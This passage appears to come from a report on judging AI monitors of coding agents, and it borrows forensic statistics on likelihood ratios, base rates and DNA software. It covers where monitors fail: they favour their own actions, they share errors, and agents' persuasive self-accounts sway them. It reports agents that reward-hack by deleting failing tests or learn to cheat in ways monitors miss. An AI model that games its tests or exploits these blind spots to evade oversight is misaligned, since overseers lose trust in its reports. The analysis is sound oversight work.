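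Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. Its judgment shifted more when the action appeared in its own side of the conversation, especially when the model had actually just produced it. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help. The obvious precaution is to run the monitor in a fresh conversation, which adds very little overhead.

Tests on known cases can miss this bias. It was weak or absent when models rated work by people or by other models, even if the conversation made that work look like their own. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of transcripts could therefore measure a good detection rate and not know that the rate is lower when the monitor judges its own actions.

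A fresh conversation may not remove every kind of favouritism. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and models preferred text from related models. Such preferences can be legitimate, since a stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Neither kind of favouritism readily explains why the analysts in the Hugging Face investigation were charitable, because they were reading transcripts rather than their own earlier turns, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a different OpenAI model.

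### When the agent explains itself

A transcript often contains the agent's own account of what it did, and that account may sway a monitor's verdict. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, looked for signs of this while training a small model on programming problems that it could cheat on. The small model lost reward whenever a larger model, acting as the judge, detected cheating.

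The judge missed cheating slightly more often when the answer came with explanatory text or apparent justifications. The correlations were tiny (at most 0.12, where 1 is a perfect relationship), and they don't show that the text misled the judge, because answers with more explanation may have differed in other ways. Still, some kinds of explanation became several times as common among cheating answers when the model trained against the judge, as one would expect if they helped it escape the penalty. But the kind of text with the strongest correlation did not become more common.

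An agent's account can also contain something the monitor needs, such as a pointer to the company's instructions. A developer could have the monitor record and score the agent's actions before it sees the account, then score the session again after reading it. If the score falls sharply, the overseer can look for what in the account caused the drop and check whether the log supports it.

### When two monitors agree

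Suppose two monitors read the same 10,000 sessions, and each raises 180 correct flags and 196 false ones, like the monitor in the earlier example. The table shows what happens if the overseer looks only at sessions that both flag. All the numbers are invented.

| How often the second monitor repeats the first one's false flags | Bad sessions both flag | Harmless sessions both flag | Share of joint flags that are right | Bad sessions both miss |
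|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 162 | 4 | 98% | 2 |
| 10% | 162 | 20 | 89% | 2 |
| 80% (and the monitors mostly catch the same bad sessions) | 176 | 157 | 53% | 16 |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, a second flag is very strong evidence, because the second monitor wrongly flags only 2% of harmless sessions and so repeats only about four of the first monitor's 196 false flags. If it repeats 80% of them, a joint flag is right 53% of the time, hardly better than the 48% for a single flag. Both monitors have the same accuracy in every row, so testing each one separately would not reveal whether their errors are independent.

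Shared errors also make it less reassuring when neither monitor raises a flag. If the errors are independent, the two monitors together miss two of the 200 bad sessions. In the last row they miss 16, not much better than the 20 either would miss alone.

Monitors built on the same model are likely to make the same errors. Using models from different developers may help, but it can't make up for missing evidence. If the log leaves out step 12, where the agent read the instruction to delete the old tests, two unrelated monitors may both flag the deletion and give the same convincing reason. The experts in the Mayfield case likewise all examined the same misleading pair of prints.

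Wong and colleagues found that a monitor can be less effective at discouraging cheating during training when its errors follow a pattern. They compared real monitors with artificial ones, which they made by flipping some of the correct labels at random. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time discouraged cheating as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The model could learn what the real monitors tended to miss, but random errors had no pattern to learn. If two monitors tend to miss the same things, an agent that learns to exploit this can get past both.

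A developer can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same known cases and counting the mistakes they share. With the numbers in the table, about four shared false flags would suggest that the errors are close to independent, while 100 would mean that the second monitor adds little. The developer should also count shared misses, because monitors with different false alarms can still overlook the same attacks.

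## How far should a flag and its reason move an overseer's belief?

An overseer who knows a monitor's detection rate, its false-positive rate and the base rate can calculate how likely a flag is to be right. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 2% is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is:

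posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the overseer sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate.

### What a flag is worth

If a monitor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate reads 100,000 transcripts, 2% of them bad, it flags 1,960 of the 2,000 bad transcripts and 4,900 of the 98,000 harmless ones, so 29% of its flags are right. These rates are illustrative, although 2% is close to the rate of severe misbehaviour that Zhang found in public coding sessions. In terms of odds, a flag multiplies the prior odds of 1/49 by a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6, which gives 0.4, or 2 to 5.

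The flag has raised the probability from 2% to 29%, but the session is still more likely to be harmless than bad. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same monitor would raise 98 true flags and 4,995 false ones, so a flag would be right about 2% of the time. If half the transcripts were bad, a flag would be right 95% of the time.

Many tests use an even split of good and bad runs, which can make a poor monitor look better than it is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses matched pairs of ethical and unethical runs to test whether models can predict from an agent's early steps that it will go on to do something unethical. It scores the models by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. One very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas and beat three purpose-built safety models. But a monitor that flags every run would also score 0.667 when half the runs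 are bad, and only 0.04 when 2% are.

A flag's worth depends on the monitor's detection rate as well as its false-positive rate. PCAST wrote that a forensic method's false-positive rate should certainly be below 5%. *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017) objects that a test with a 10% false-positive rate and a 70% detection rate has a likelihood ratio of 7, enough to raise a probability of 33% to 78%. The objection is sound. If two monitors both have a 5% false-positive rate, one that catches 98% of bad sessions has a likelihood ratio of 19.6, while one that catches 10% has a ratio of only 2.

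### What the reason adds

The overseer needs a separate likelihood ratio for the reason. Because the overseer has already counted the flag, this ratio is how often such a reason accompanies true flags divided by how often it accompanies false ones.

Suppose the monitor writes a fluent justification for 95% of its true flags and 90% of its false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so a fluent justification raises the probability that the flag is true from 29% to only 30%. Now suppose the monitor cites a line in the log, and the overseer reads the line and finds that it supports the accusation. If that happens for 90% of true flags and 15% of false ones, the ratio is 6 and the probability rises from 29% to 71%. If the line does not support the accusation, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.85 and the probability falls from 29% to 4.5%.

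The table gives the probability that the session is bad at three base rates.

| Evidence | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 69% | 29% | 1.9% |
| Flag with a fluent justification | 70% | 30% | 2.0% |
| Flag with a cited line that checks out | 93% | 71% | 11% |
| Flag with a cited line that does not check out | 20% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

The figures for fluent justifications are invented, but there is good reason to expect a ratio near 1. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the better explanations were at convincing people an AI's answer was correct, the worse people were at noticing wrong answers. The content of an explanation can be more informative than its fluency. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared the words language models cited with the words simpler, transparent classifiers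 relied on. When a model's answer was right, its explanation cited more of the evidence for that answer and less of the evidence against it. An overseer reading one explanation would struggle to see this difference, but a tester could turn it into a likelihood ratio.

### Why the ratio has to be measured

The 15% in the example has to be measured because, as with the bullet-lead evidence, how suspicious a line looks does not show how common such lines are. The figure also depends on how hard the monitor searches, since it may nearly always find something that looks bad in a transcript of 300 steps. PCAST notes a similar problem with fingerprint matches found by searching a database of 100,000 people. Some statisticians would start from odds of 1 to 100,000 for such a match, because a large search is more likely to turn up a chance resemblance.

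To measure the ratio, a tester needs flags that people have established to be true or false, and reviewers who check the cited lines without knowing which flags are true. A small sample leaves the ratio very uncertain. If the cited line checks out for 3 of 20 false flags, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 36%, which puts the final probability between 50% and 87%. With 30 of 200, the final probability is between 64% and 77%.

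The ratio can also change after someone has measured it. If the developer trains the monitor to cite a log line every time, the monitor may learn to support its false flags with accurate lines that show nothing wrong. The 15% would then rise, and an accurate line would be weaker evidence that a flag is correct.

Overseers can easily count the same evidence twice. A monitor that writes "this agent acted suspiciously and needs review" has only restated its verdict. If it writes this with every flag, the sentence has a ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 29%. An overseer who treats the sentence as a second, independent flag would multiply the odds by 19.6 again and reach 89%. The same mistake is possible when a monitor cites two lines about one deletion. If the second line is true whenever the first is, it adds nothing, but counting both at a ratio of 6 would raise the probability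 to 94%.

### Testimony and pointers

An overseer can believe a stated reason because the monitor wrote it, or can use it to find the evidence and check it. The ratio of 6 applies when the overseer checks the evidence. An overseer who reads "the agent deleted the test at step 47" without opening step 47 is relying only on the monitor's word, and a monitor can write a sentence like that for nearly every false flag.

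Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that its faithfulness to the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant. The paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation made verification possible, people working with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but the explanation may have added nothing beyond the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but someone has to judge whether each explanation made verification possible, and a person who knows the results could easily judge the successful ones more generously.

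Fok's claim also concerns single decisions, so it leaves open the other uses of a faithful reason, such as repairing the monitor.

Some checks can also confirm a claim but can't refute it. A valid route through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, but if the route fails, another may still work. Likewise, a monitor that cites the wrong step may still have flagged a bad session, so a failed check in the example leaves a 4.5% chance that the session is bad.

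The report on the deleted test contains several kinds of reason, which differ in how much an overseer can check.

| Kind of reason | Example | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation or cited action | The agent wrote "all tests pass" | Whether the words or action are in the log, and what surrounds them |
| Causal story | The agent deleted the test because it kept failing | The order of events, but not that one caused the other |
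| Claim about intent | The agent meant to hide the failure | Very little, unless the monitor quotes a plan from the agent's reasoning |
| Stated confidence | 86 out of 100 | Nothing in this session, only the monitor's record at that score |

A causal story or a claim about intent is more useful when the overseer breaks it into parts. If the agent deleted the test to hide a failure, the failures should come before the deletion, and the closing message should not mention the deletion. The overseer can check both facts, but they would also fit a case where the agent deleted the test for an innocent reason. How often they would appear in innocent cases is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

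### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A monitor is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were correct.

Overconfident scores can still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems in geometry and then attempted them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%. Still, a resolved problem had about a 71% chance of having received a higher estimate than an unresolved one, compared with 50% for guessing.

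These results show how to treat a confidence score as evidence. The model gave an estimate of 70% or more to six of the nine problems it resolved and 20 of the 78 it did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of (6/9) / (20/78), or 2.6. It resolved 23% of the problems it had rated that highly, compared with 10% of all the problems, so a high estimate was evidence of success but overstated its probability. The ratio is rough because there were only nine successes, and predicting one's own success at mathematics is a different task from judging a transcript.

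Newer models may be better at stating their confidence. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tested up to 18 models on judging summaries and other text. For OpenAI's newer models, stated confidence was more reliable on subjective questions than the probabilities the models assign to each possible next word. Earlier researchers had recommended using those probabilities and ignoring stated confidence.

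Hsiao also tried a prompt that warned the judges they had been overconfident before and had them argue for both answers before choosing one. With this prompt, the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence and accuracy fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points, but older models became less accurate. The study left out coding and many agent tasks, so a developer would have to test the method on transcripts of that work.

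Developers can't assume that a better model states its confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated. Developers can correct a monitor's scores using cases where the right answer is known. But *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of AI judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

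Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead when the base rate changes. Suppose sessions that score 86 are bad 86% of the time in a test where half of all sessions are bad. The odds that such a session is bad are about 6 to 1, and since the prior odds in the test were even, the score's likelihood ratio is also about 6. If 2% of sessions are bad in ordinary use, the same score means about an 11% chance that the session is bad.

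### Numbers or words

Forensic scientists have argued for decades about how to report the strength of evidence. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes an approach that goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1977. The expert supplies the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds, which depend on the rest of the case. This division also suits monitoring, because whoever tests a monitor can measure the ratio but may not know the base rate where an overseer works.

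Ypma (2024), in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, calculated these ratios from black-box studies. In one firearms study, examiners declared a match for 1,076 of 1,429 bullets that came from the gun in question (75%) and 20 of 2,891 that did not (0.7%), a ratio of about 109. The ratio was 376 for fingerprints and 17 for handwriting. Both experts and the public expect the ratio for a fingerprint match to be more than 100,000.

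Ypma calls the results ballpark figures, partly because several of the studies used unusually hard comparisons. But the method avoids the dispute over whether an inconclusive answer is an error, because each answer gets its own ratio. The three grades of inconclusive answer for bullets had ratios of about 1, 1/3 and 1/10, so the last was fairly good evidence that the gun had not fired the bullet. A tester could also calculate a ratio for a monitor's "unsure".

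One word can also cover evidence of very different strengths. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024, *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*) estimated a ratio for each pair of bullets from the spread of examiners' answers. Among 17 pairs that most examiners called an identification, the ratios ran from about 5 to more than 100,000, with a median of about 280. Only one exceeded 10,000, the strength the researchers think "identification" may imply. The highest values depend heavily on the statistical model, but the low ones still show that "identification" can overstate weak evidence. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026, *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*) reached a similar conclusion about face comparisons.

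Verbal scales are meant to solve this by tying each phrase to a range of ratios. *Four model variants within a continuous forensic DNA mixture interpretation framework* reproduces one from 2009, in which a ratio between 1 and 10 is "weak", one between 10 and 100 is "moderate" and one over a million is "extremely strong". The cited log line in the example counts as weak evidence on this scale, although it raises the probability from 29% to 71%. The flag and the line together have a ratio of 118, one band above "moderate", but at a base rate of 0.1% the session still has an 89% chance of being harmless.

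Numerical likelihood ratios have problems too. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) warns that people may take a ratio of 100 to mean that the suspect is 100 times more likely to be guilty than innocent, which is true only if the prior odds were even. Lund (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, objects that a juror who reviewed the same evidence might reach a different ratio from the expert's. Presenting the expert's ratio without a statement of uncertainty treats it as a perfect measurement.

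According to *Current state*, a review of how experts assess DNA results, the European guideline requires experts to express the strength of evidence as a number, while the UK regulator's code allows a verbal assessment in appropriate circumstances. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests giving the number first and adding a table of prior and posterior odds. Such a table would suit overseers because it makes the base rate hard to overlook. If a monitor writes "strong evidence" without a measured likelihood ratio behind it, the overseer can't tell from those words how strong the evidence is.

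### When to act

The probability of misconduct at which an overseer should act depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *W* be the harm of acting against a harmless session and *L* the harm of failing to act on a bad one. If the session is bad with probability *p*, acting is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when the odds of misconduct, *p* / (1 − *p*), exceed *W* / *L*.

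*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats allowing a dangerous action as 50 times as bad as sending a harmless one to a person. At that ratio, reading a transcript is justified when the chance that the flag is right exceeds about 2%, and a flag alone has a 29% chance. If suspending the agent in error would do as much harm as letting a bad session continue, the threshold for suspension is 50%. A flag alone does not reach that, but a flag with a cited line that checks out does. If wrongly announcing that a model had deceived its user would be 19 times as harmful as staying silent about a real case, the threshold for an announcement is 95%, which the flag does not reach even with the verified line.

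With a threshold of 2%, the overseer should also read the flagged transcripts whose cited line did not check out, since 4.5% of them are bad. Reading all 6,860 flagged transcripts would take about 570 hours at five minutes each. Checking the cited lines first would let the overseer start with the 2,499 transcripts whose lines check out, which include 1,764 of the 1,960 bad ones. Discarding the rest would miss the other 196 bad transcripts.

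Reviewing every action may not be safest if it exhausts the reviewer. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. Sending this reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. The result depends on Turan's assumptions about how people tire, and the actions were deliberately hard to judge, so the percentages do not describe real overseers. But the simulation does show that one harm of a false flag is that it takes attention away from the next flag.

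### When the monitor raises no flag

The lack of a flag is also evidence that a session is harmless. In the example, the monitor passes 93,100 harmless sessions and 40 bad ones, so about one in 2,300 unflagged sessions is bad, compared with one in 50 of all sessions. The likelihood ratio is the miss rate divided by the share of harmless sessions that the monitor passes, which is 0.02 / 0.95, or about 1/48.

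That reassurance depends almost entirely on the detection rate. If the monitor caught only 80% of bad sessions, roughly what the strongest monitors managed for sandbagging, it would miss 400, and about one in 230 unflagged sessions would be bad. In the independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, which used deliberately ambiguous tasks, the monitor allowed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and 80% of those it should have allowed. Its approval on those tasks had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it gave essentially no evidence that an action should be allowed.

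Developers often don't know this ratio for real traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how often its internal monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real use. Zhang's team was especially careful to avoid false positives when building its judge for severe cases. That makes a flag stronger evidence of misbehaviour, but if the judge misses more bad sessions as a result, the absence of a flag is weaker evidence that a session was safe.

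Some monitors also explain why they passed a session, as o4-mini did when it missed the tampered clock. A general statement such as "the agent's changes are routine" adds nothing to the verdict if the monitor writes it equally often for harmless sessions and for the bad ones it misses. It could even be a slight warning sign, because confident reassurance may be more common among the misses if the agent's persuasive account of itself caused some of them.

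A specific reassurance can be more useful. If the monitor writes that all 41 tests still exist and are unchanged, a simple program can compare the test files from before and after the session. This check would have exposed the deleted refund test. If the files match, the overseer can rule out a deleted or altered test, but not other kinds of misconduct.

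## Is testing enough, or must a machine's reasoning be open to inspection?

A programmer can read a short script that compares test files and confirm that it does what its author intended, but nobody can yet do that with a monitor built on a language model. Courts have faced a related problem since at least 2012, because prosecutors use software to interpret DNA evidence and the software's makers often refuse to let the defence examine it.

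### Software that weighs mixed DNA

A DNA profile lists the two variants a person carries at each of a set of places in the genome. Laboratory equipment displays the variants as peaks, and more DNA gives a taller peak. If several people have touched a door handle, their peaks overlap. Some peaks may be missing for someone who left very little DNA, and the process also creates small false ones.

Analysts once estimated the rarity of a DNA profile by simple multiplication. *First impressions matter* explains that with complex mixtures, they could not be sure whether four, five or six people had contributed, or whether a small peak was noise. An analyst who settled on one interpretation before calculating could also bias the result.

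According to *When algorithms testify*, probabilistic genotyping software works out which combinations of contributors could plausibly explain the peaks in a DNA profile. It then gives a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the peaks would be if the suspect had contributed DNA with how probable they would be if someone else had instead.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 8% of people carry the same two variants as the suspect at one place in the genome. After analysing the peaks, the software gives a 60% probability that the unknown contributor carries them too. The likelihood ratio for that place is 0.60 / 0.08, or 7.5. If ten independent places each give 7.5, the software multiplies the ratios and reports a total of about 560 million.

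Small differences in assumptions also multiply. If another program used a probability of 30% instead of 60% at every place, its final ratio would be about 550,000, roughly a thousandth as large.

### Disputes over tests, results and code

*DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes a study in which 31 laboratories tested STRmix, one of the main programs, on 2,825 mixtures and found that it performed consistently. But in a 2021 draft review of DNA mixture methods, NIST, the US standards agency, found too little public data to independently assess the reliability of these methods, including the software.

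Developers have also helped produce much of the evidence for their own products. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) compared TrueAllele, which Mark Perlin developed, with older methods on samples from 72 criminal cases. Real cases can show whether software gets more information out of a sample, but they can't establish on their own that a reported match is right, because nobody knows for certain who left the DNA.

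Running two programs on one sample is a partial check. STRmix and TrueAllele gave conflicting results in the New York murder case that PCAST discussed. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports closer agreement between STRmix and EuroForMix, a program whose code is public, with ratios for mixtures generally within a factor of ten. A tenfold difference hardly matters if the ratios are one billion and ten billion. But if they are 20 and 200, and the odds that the suspect contributed are 1 to 100 based on the other evidence, the probability rises to 17% with one program and 67% with the other. A jury that hears only one result can't know how much it depended on the choice of program.

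Defendants have therefore asked to see the source code, and courts have disagreed about whether they may. The table lists rulings discussed in *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024).

| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *Commonwealth v. Foley*, Pennsylvania, 2012 | Refused independent scientists access, reasoning that nobody could market the software if it were available free |
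| *United States v. Johnson*, federal court in New York, 2016 | Ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its own DNA program |
| *State v. Pickett*, New Jersey, 2021 | Ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code to the defence |
| *People v. Wakefield*, New York, 2022 | Accepted the software as reliable, although its developer had taken part in many of the validation studies |

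The New York City program is the best evidence that inspecting how a program works can help. After the judge ordered disclosure, concerns about the program's accuracy came to light and the laboratory stopped using it. In 2019 another judge found that a court had been wrong to rely on the program, and noted estimates that it reached an incorrect conclusion more than half the time when a sample had four or more contributors. The commercial argument for secrecy in *Foley* has no bearing on whether a program's result is right.

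### The argument for measured accuracy

On one view, test results are what matter, and a demand for explanations is at best a distraction. The argument has four premises:

1. People who act on a verdict need to know how likely it is to be right.
2. Tests on known cases measure this directly.
3. Knowing how a method works can't replace those tests, and people can use a well-tested method without knowing how it works.
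4. An explanation of a single verdict can be false and still persuade people.

Medicine supports the third premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. By contrast, TrueAllele's developer had sound mathematics, but it didn't show whether the program worked on real mixtures. There is also good evidence for the fourth premise. AI judges swayed by invented labels didn't mention the labels in any of 3,400 reasons, and in the DeepMind experiment, the fullest explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

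The second premise is the weakest, because a test measures accuracy only on cases like those it includes. The New York City program could have had good average accuracy if most test samples had two contributors, but that average would have misled a defendant whose sample had five.

### The argument for interpretable systems

Garrett, who had co-written the review of wrongful convictions, and Rudin, a computer scientist, want criminal courts to use "glass box" systems, which are designed so that people can fully understand them. The argument for requiring such systems, which draws mainly on Garrett and Rudin, can be set out as follows:

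1. Criminal justice data contain many errors, and tests can't cover every combination of circumstances.
2. To find an error in a particular case, people need to see how the system got from the data to its result.
3. An accused person must be able to contest that result, and a good average does not answer an objection about one case.
4. Interpretable systems can be as accurate as black boxes, or more accurate, so requiring them does not mean accepting worse decisions.

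Garrett and Rudin conclude that the government should have to justify any AI system that lawyers, judges and jurors can't fully understand. They leave open whether criminal courts should use AI at all.

Suppose a court uses a points system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the defendant's record mistakenly includes someone else's conviction. A defendant who can see that the system added three points for that conviction can correct the mistake. If the system gives only a number, the defendant may never learn that the conviction affected it, even if researchers have tested the system on thousands of other people.

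Testers can measure a machine's accuracy without knowing how it reaches its decisions, as the FBI did with fingerprint examiners. Garrett and Rudin therefore go too far in claiming that people must be able to interpret AI before they can assess whether it is beneficial.

The fourth premise is also harder to defend for monitors. A points system can work well when it uses a few facts, such as age and previous convictions. A monitor has to understand code, instructions and conversation across hundreds of steps, and nobody has shown that an interpretable system can do this as well as a language model. Two fixed rules beat the language models in Kezendirane's test, but the person who wrote the rules already knew which tricks to look for. Developers should use such rules for the tricks they know about, but they still need another way to catch the rest.

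"Black box" can mean two things. DNA software is a black box mainly because companies keep its code secret, so a judge can order them to disclose it. A language model is a black box because its calculations are too complex for people to follow, and publishing every number in it would not change that.

Neither argument supports relying on the paragraph a monitor writes to justify its verdict. That paragraph is not a test result, and it does not make the monitor's reasoning open to inspection, because it may omit what produced the verdict.

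### Letting the other side run the tests

Supporters of testing have a good reply to the objection about individual cases, which is to let the opposing party test the machine. This doesn't require access to the code. A defence expert could make mixtures from known people that match the disputed sample in the number of contributors and the amount of DNA, then count how often the software implicates someone who did not contribute. The expert could also rerun the real sample with five assumed contributors instead of four. If the likelihood ratio fell from a million to ten, the jury would know that the result depended on a guess about the number of contributors.

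A right to run tests is worth little to a defendant who can't pay for them. In the wrongful convictions that Garrett and Neufeld reviewed, defence lawyers seldom had experts of their own. Testers also find only the faults they think to look for, and reading the code can suggest where to look. Courts should therefore let the defence both test DNA software and read its code. With AI monitors, overseers have to rely mostly on testing until people can understand what a language model is doing.

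### Where Rule 707 stands

US rule-makers drafted Rule 707 to extend Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine conclusions offered as evidence without an expert. Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply to a witness who ran the system without knowing how it works.

Public comments on the August 2025 draft were mixed, and many commenters thought its phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) therefore revised the draft in May to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require notice to the other side. The new version also requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

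The committee's draft note to judges takes a position between the two arguments. If nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering it has not shown the method to be reliable. But that party can overcome the problem if an expert describes how developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Under the note, judges should also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. This is a sensible compromise because secrecy and complexity count against the evidence, but good tests can still show that it is reliable.

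None of this is in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment yet, and to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

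The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't tell a court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend this rule to statements by AI, so a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Courts would then use the rule's exceptions to help decide which AI statements to admit.

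The committee thought the hearsay rule probably would not work, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer could question a language model, but its answers would be new text that might be no more faithful than its first explanation. The lawyer would learn more by changing the evidence and running the model again.

### How monitors differ from forensic examiners

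Monitors are easy to rerun, which strengthens the case for testing them. Showing that an error rate is very low takes thousands of trials. The FBI needed 169 examiners to get about 4,000 comparisons of prints from different fingers, while one monitor can judge that many transcripts. Developers therefore have less excuse than forensic laboratories had for not measuring error rates, although people still have to establish the right answer for each transcript.

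Testers can also alter the evidence in the disputed case. Suppose the monitor flags a team's agent for deleting the refund test, and the team objects. The team could move the company's instruction to delete old tests from step 12 to step 46, just before the deletion, and run the monitor 50 times on each version. If the monitor flags the original 48 times and the altered version five times, it probably overlooked the instruction in the original or failed to connect it with the deletion. If it flags both versions 48 times, it may not distinguish authorised deletions from unauthorised ones.

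Overseers can alter a transcript and run the monitor on it again, with no memory of the first run. They can't test a fingerprint examiner this way, because the examiner would remember the first comparison. Such tests partly meet the demand for interpretability, because they let people challenge a particular verdict without understanding the monitor's internal calculations. But they can't reveal everything that affected the verdict, and altering the transcript may introduce inconsistencies that affect the new one.

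Frequent updates make a monitor's test results go out of date sooner. The FBI's fingerprint studies of 2011 and 2025 found similar rates of false matches, so an older study of examiners can remain useful for years. A developer may replace the model behind a monitor every few months, and the new one can behave differently with the same instructions, as Hall and Thompson found when two newer models refused to label transcripts at all. Forensic scientists can establish foundational validity for a method that thousands of examiners share, but a monitor's test results apply only to one model with one set of instructions. The agents being monitored also change, so a monitor can become less accurate even if it stays the same.

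Agents may also adapt to the monitor. A burglar can wear gloves but can't change his fingerprints to exploit an examiner's habits. But in the training experiments by Wong and colleagues, a model learned to cheat in ways that its monitors tended to miss. An upper confidence bound doesn't account for such adaptation, because it is valid only if future cases resemble those in the test. A detection rate measured on agents that weren't trying to evade the monitor may therefore be far higher than the rate for agents that are.

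Makers of DNA software want secrecy mainly for commercial reasons, but the developer of an AI monitor can reasonably worry that publishing the monitor's instructions would help agents evade it. That worry justifies making independent testers' access confidential, but it doesn't justify refusing them access.

A single fault in a monitor can also affect every session. In the 2014 Ames firearms study, a handful of examiners made nearly all the false matches, so most defendants would have had an examiner more reliable than the average error rate suggests. But if a company uses one monitor for everything, every team depends on that monitor. A 2% false-positive rate could mean that it wrongly flags a few sessions in every team, or that it wrongly flags every session from the one team in 50 that keeps its instructions in an unusual place. An overall average can't distinguish these situations, so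 testers need to report results separately for different kinds of work.

Shared faults are easier to correct, though. When the FBI announced the early results of its hair review, reviewers had yet to reach most of the cases. A developer who finds a fault in a monitor, by contrast, can fix it and run the new version on every stored transcript. This works only if someone has kept the transcripts, and reproducing an old verdict also requires the old model and instructions. In its draft note, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules asks what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

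### Starting an inquiry or ending one

A developer might object that this testing is excessive because a monitor only tells people where to look. PCAST accepted that detectives may use exploratory methods to find leads. If a flag leads someone to read a transcript that proves misconduct, the finding rests on the transcript. People can accept that finding without knowing the monitor's error rate, just as a court can convict on good evidence found through an anonymous tip.

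This defence works only if the inquiry really tests the flag. In the Mayfield case, two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the wrong match, and the two FBI examiners already knew their colleague's conclusion. An overseer who opens the cited line, sees a deletion and closes the case as confirmed has treated the flag as a judgement. The inquiry should also look for evidence that would clear the agent, such as an instruction to delete the test, and its conclusion should not depend on the monitor's score.

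Some monitors make final decisions from the start, rather than producing leads for a person to investigate. When the agent that reviews Codex's requests denies one, Codex usually looks for another route, and no person considers whether the denial was right. The harm may be small if the denial only slows the task.

Most important, the defence covers only flags. People may investigate a session the monitor flags, but they usually don't investigate one it passes. If the monitor passes a session in which an agent quietly copied customer data, that verdict is final unless a random check or a later complaint leads someone to review the session. A developer can therefore tolerate many false flags if people have time to investigate them, but can't use PCAST's exception for leads to avoid measuring how many bad sessions the monitor misses.

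## What should a monitor have to pass before its reasons are relied on?

A reasonable standard for AI monitors has four parts. Independent testers measure the monitor's errors on known cases. The developer keeps measuring them in daily use. Someone tests the stated reasons separately from the verdicts. The monitor's reports contain only claims that these tests support.

### Testing the method on known cases

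Before testing, the developer writes down what the monitor is for and what result counts as a pass, as Kezendirane did. People with no stake in the outcome then run it on transcripts like those it will read in practice, including harmless ones that look suspicious. They publish upper confidence bounds for the rates of misses and false flags, report every refusal and "unsure" answer, and give separate results for each kind of task.

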